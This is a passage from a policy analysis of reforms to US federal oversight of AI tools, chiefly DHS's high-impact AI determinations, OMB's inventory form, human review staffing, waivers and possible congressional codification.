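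The easiest reforms are changes to OMB's form. Bowman told FedScoop that DHS should justify every downgrade in writing. M-25-21 already requires this, so OMB would only need to add a field for the reason. DHS had 49 determinations in January, and writing a paragraph on each would take little work if officials have documented their reasons as the memo requires. OMB could also ask when an agency finished testing a tool and when it stopped using it. Readers could then tell what DHS was doing between April and July, which Anex-Ries asked about.

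Publishing impact assessments, as Canada does, would give the public much more information than "yes" or "in progress". DHS has to write the assessments anyway, so the main extra work would be removing sensitive details. But officials might write more cautiously if they knew the public would read them.

A broader definition of high-impact AI would require considerably more work. Friedler suggested to FedScoop that OMB replace "principal basis" with a simpler question, "Is it part of the decision-making process?" That would almost certainly cover ELITE and probably the surveillance towers. If it covered all 49 tools that DHS exempted in January, the department's high-impact list would grow from 55 to 104, and each new tool would need testing, an assessment and trained operators. The broader definition would also cover some tools that hardly affect anyone's rights, which could take staff time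 away from the dangerous ones. OMB could limit the extra work by requiring only basic testing and monitoring for tools that play a minor part in decisions.

Agencies may struggle to find enough people to review AI output. At an event in October 2026, an Agriculture Department official said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A CBP adviser at the same event supported human review. DHS's main reason for exempting tools like ELITE is that officers check the output, and it would lose that reason if CBP or ICE cut back on review.

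Rebuilding DHS's privacy and civil rights offices would give the department reviewers whose job isn't to promote AI. This would probably be the most expensive reform because it requires permanent staff, but the inspector general blamed a lack of resources for much of the weak oversight found in 2025. More guidance would also help those reviewers. GAO (2026) found that OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. Additional guidance would be fairly cheap for OMB to write, though agencies would then have to follow it.

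DHS could fix the waiver clause in Directive 139-08 by requiring each waiver to have an end date, a review by the privacy and civil rights offices, and notice to Congress. These steps might slow the department down in an emergency, but it could issue a short waiver in those cases. When secrecy is justified, DHS could notify the relevant committees privately.

Only Congress can make the inventory permanent. Extending the requirement past its deadline would cost little because agencies already compile the lists every year. Congress could also write the safeguards into law, so that no OMB director could remove them, and let people sue agencies that ignore the safeguards. People outside the executive branch could then enforce the law, but DHS would have to spend more on lawyers, and its officials might become more reluctant to disclose anything the law doesn't require.
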